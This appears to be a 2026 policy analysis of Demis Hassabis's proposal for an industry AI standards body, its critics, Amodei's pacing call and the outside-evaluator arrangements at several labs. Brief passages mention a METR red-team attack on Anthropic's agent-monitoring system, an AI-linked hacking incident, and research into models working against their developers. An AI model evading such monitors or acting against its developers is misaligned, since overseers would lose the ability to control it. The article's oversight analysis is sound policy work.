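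Companies had tried this twice by the time Charnock and colleagues wrote. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research staff spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but could not question the model involved. The first trial is encouraging for such a small effort, but the second shows how much outside investigators depend on the terms of access, which the company sets.

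### Too weak, or unnecessary?

Soares said Hassabis had proposed a way to find out whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This is too harsh, since a model that failed would eventually be barred from the American market, and the body could later coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis doesn't explain what result would trigger a slowdown, who on the board would vote for it, how long it would last or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

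Scher doubted that the body could carry out, verify or enforce a slowdown. He has some support within the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to the statement, the world currently lacks both the technical and the governance tools to do this. If that is right, Hassabis has given the body a task that nobody yet knows how to do, although the body might be a sensible place to work it out.

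Other critics object to giving the industry so much influence. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, wants to prohibit superintelligence, "not give industry regulatory power". Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher and forecaster, considers the proposal better than nothing but no substitute for full government action. He thinks FINRA is a poor model because the companies might come to control their regulator. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by the laboratories could ever tell them to stop.

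Hassabis can point to the independent majority on the board and to federal oversight, but he does not say which agency would act as the SEC does for FINRA, or what it could overrule. Another defence, in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, is that exempting start-ups and universities answers the charge of regulatory capture. The exemption addresses the charge that big companies would use the rules to crush small ones, but not Wildeford's worry that they would soften the rules for themselves.

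Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disagreed, arguing that AI is like other software and that existing laws and incentives are enough. That June, the Trump administration had used existing law to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call". A company that dislikes regulation might still prefer a known test to an unpredictable order.

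Armstrong's argument is better as a warning about delay, since losing a month matters when new models appear every few weeks. Hassabis would presumably reply that only a handful of laboratories would have to wait, and all for the same length of time.

He also had supporters. Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed Hassabis's framework for outside testing and said everyone at the frontier now agreed such testing was necessary. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thought the proposal was good as far as it went. He called it the least Hassabis could do, and meant that as high praise.

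### What he has said about slowing down

In mid-2025 Steven Levy of WIRED asked Hassabis about pausing AI development. Hassabis said he didn't think "today's systems are posing any sort of existential risk", according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*. He didn't say in that answer what a dangerous system would look like, but he left room to change his mind as models improved.

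At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he said, but added that it would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards (New Savanna). A month later, in Delhi, the BBC asked whether he could slow development himself to give specialists more time. He replied that his company could contribute but was only one participant among many (Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026)).

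In the July essay, Hassabis no longer required every country to agree to a slowdown beforehand, only an American body that could organise the Frontier Labs, and he hoped other countries would follow. He didn't explain why a slowdown that would have been useless in January without worldwide agreement could now begin with one country. One possible reason is that American companies were far enough ahead to slow down a little without losing their lead. Another is that the freeze on Anthropic's models had shown that Washington was prepared to intervene.

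Some reports made the clause sound stronger than it is. Semafor described a potential "mandated pause", and The Next Web wrote in its headline that the body would have the power to "hit pause". Hassabis wrote only of "coordinating a slowdown", which might mean little more than arranging a meeting where the laboratories agree to wait.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an industry-wide slowdown in three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global agreement. Hassabis replied on X the same day that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (HotNews.ro's *După Musk și Altman, fondatorul Google DeepMind îl susține pe Dario Amodei* (2026)).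 He linked it to "our proposal" for a standards body. Four days later the DeepMind Institute republished the proposal with its usual disclaimer.

Hassabis had therefore endorsed the general direction without adopting any of the three steps. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) soon pointed out the difference. Amodei would have the company hire a watchdog to work inside it, while Hassabis would put the watchdog outside, with the government observing. Each arrangement covers a weakness in the other, because an evaluator inside Anthropic can see models that the company never releases, and a federal body doesn't depend on one company's continued goodwill.

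The second step also faces a legal obstacle. A court may treat rivals who agree to slow down together as a cartel, and Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that it was unclear whether competition authorities would allow such an agreement. Hassabis's plan has an advantage here, because a body with federal backing might be able to give companies permission to cooperate.

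Legg was a little less enthusiastic, telling the *Financial Times* that Amodei's idea was "worth considering" but that people needed to seriously discuss how to carry it out (凤凰网科技).

Amodei's call also drew criticism from people who wanted governments to act. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, supported it but wrote that voluntary testing before release had been right for 2023 and "isn't enough now" (The Tribune's *Direction is correct*). Hassabis's plan starts with such testing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a full pause and a ban on superintelligence.

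### The October remarks on regulation

In Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis warned of a serious security incident and called the recent hacking incidents "early warning shots" (The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026)). He said an international standards body would eventually be necessary, and that it should certify models in proportion to the risk and adapt quickly. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* profile included his remark against regulating AI before people understand it, which Kanchwala found hard to reconcile with the warning.

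The remark fits Hassabis's fairly consistent view that rules should follow the evidence. In May he told an audience at Stanford that he favoured "smart, targeted" regulation, including regular independent evaluations, over static rules that would soon be out of date (The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026)). The July essay proposes voluntary tests first, then compulsion once the tests work.

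Still, step 4 of his own plan would also be regulation, since only a government could bar a model from the American market. Taken literally, the October remark implies that this step should wait until the science has caught up, which makes his July timetable of months look very optimistic.

Some lawmakers had already acted. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a European code of practice that requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. Microsoft president Brad Smith told the same Dublin summit that the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

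### What Google committed to

Google's written policy on outside testing was similar to its rivals'. Its Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations "as appropriate", the same phrase Anthropic's policy uses. The companies diverged after Amodei's essay, when Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring evaluators inside. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues list both companies as committed and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as generally supportive, but don't list Google in either group.

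On 29 September Google signed an accord at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reports that the steps are voluntary and that the document signalled no government regulation for now. The pledge is more definite than anything Hassabis had offered on Google's behalf, because the company signed it. But the phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" could describe someone who reads documents for a week or someone who works in the building all year.

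| Company | Position on embedded evaluators in September | What it had arranged by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei committed to them, whatever rivals did | Six METR staff with employee-level access |
| OpenAI | Altman promised to do the same | Limited pilots with four organisations |
| Google | Hassabis supported the general direction; Legg thought the call worth considering | Apparently nothing similar |

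Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR's staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions such as customer data (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The article mentions Google only as a signatory of the accord.

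OpenAI's version, agreed on 16 November, is more modest. It will let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire study particular questions, such as whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers. OpenAI presented this as support for its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots but said they fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team has four months and Transluce's six weeks, they can't read the company's internal messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If these pilots satisfy the wording of the accord, Google could probably satisfy it too without letting anyone check whether Google follows its own framework.

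In Google's favour, it took part in the government's voluntary examination of Argon before release, which resembles the first stage of Hassabis's plan, and it had already used outside testers for Gemini 2.5. Such testers examine a finished or nearly finished model and cannot observe how Google's own staff use one.

Manyika told the *Financial Times* in September that the only AI race Google wanted to be in was to get the technology right. Kavukcuoglu told the same newspaper on 30 November that "being at the frontier is priority zero", and credited AI's growing role in its own development for the recent jump in Gemini's abilities (Business Standard). Google had announced Argon 18 days after Hassabis backed Amodei's call to slow down, and Carbon four weeks after Argon. Kavukcuoglu, who announced both models, has made no similar public call.
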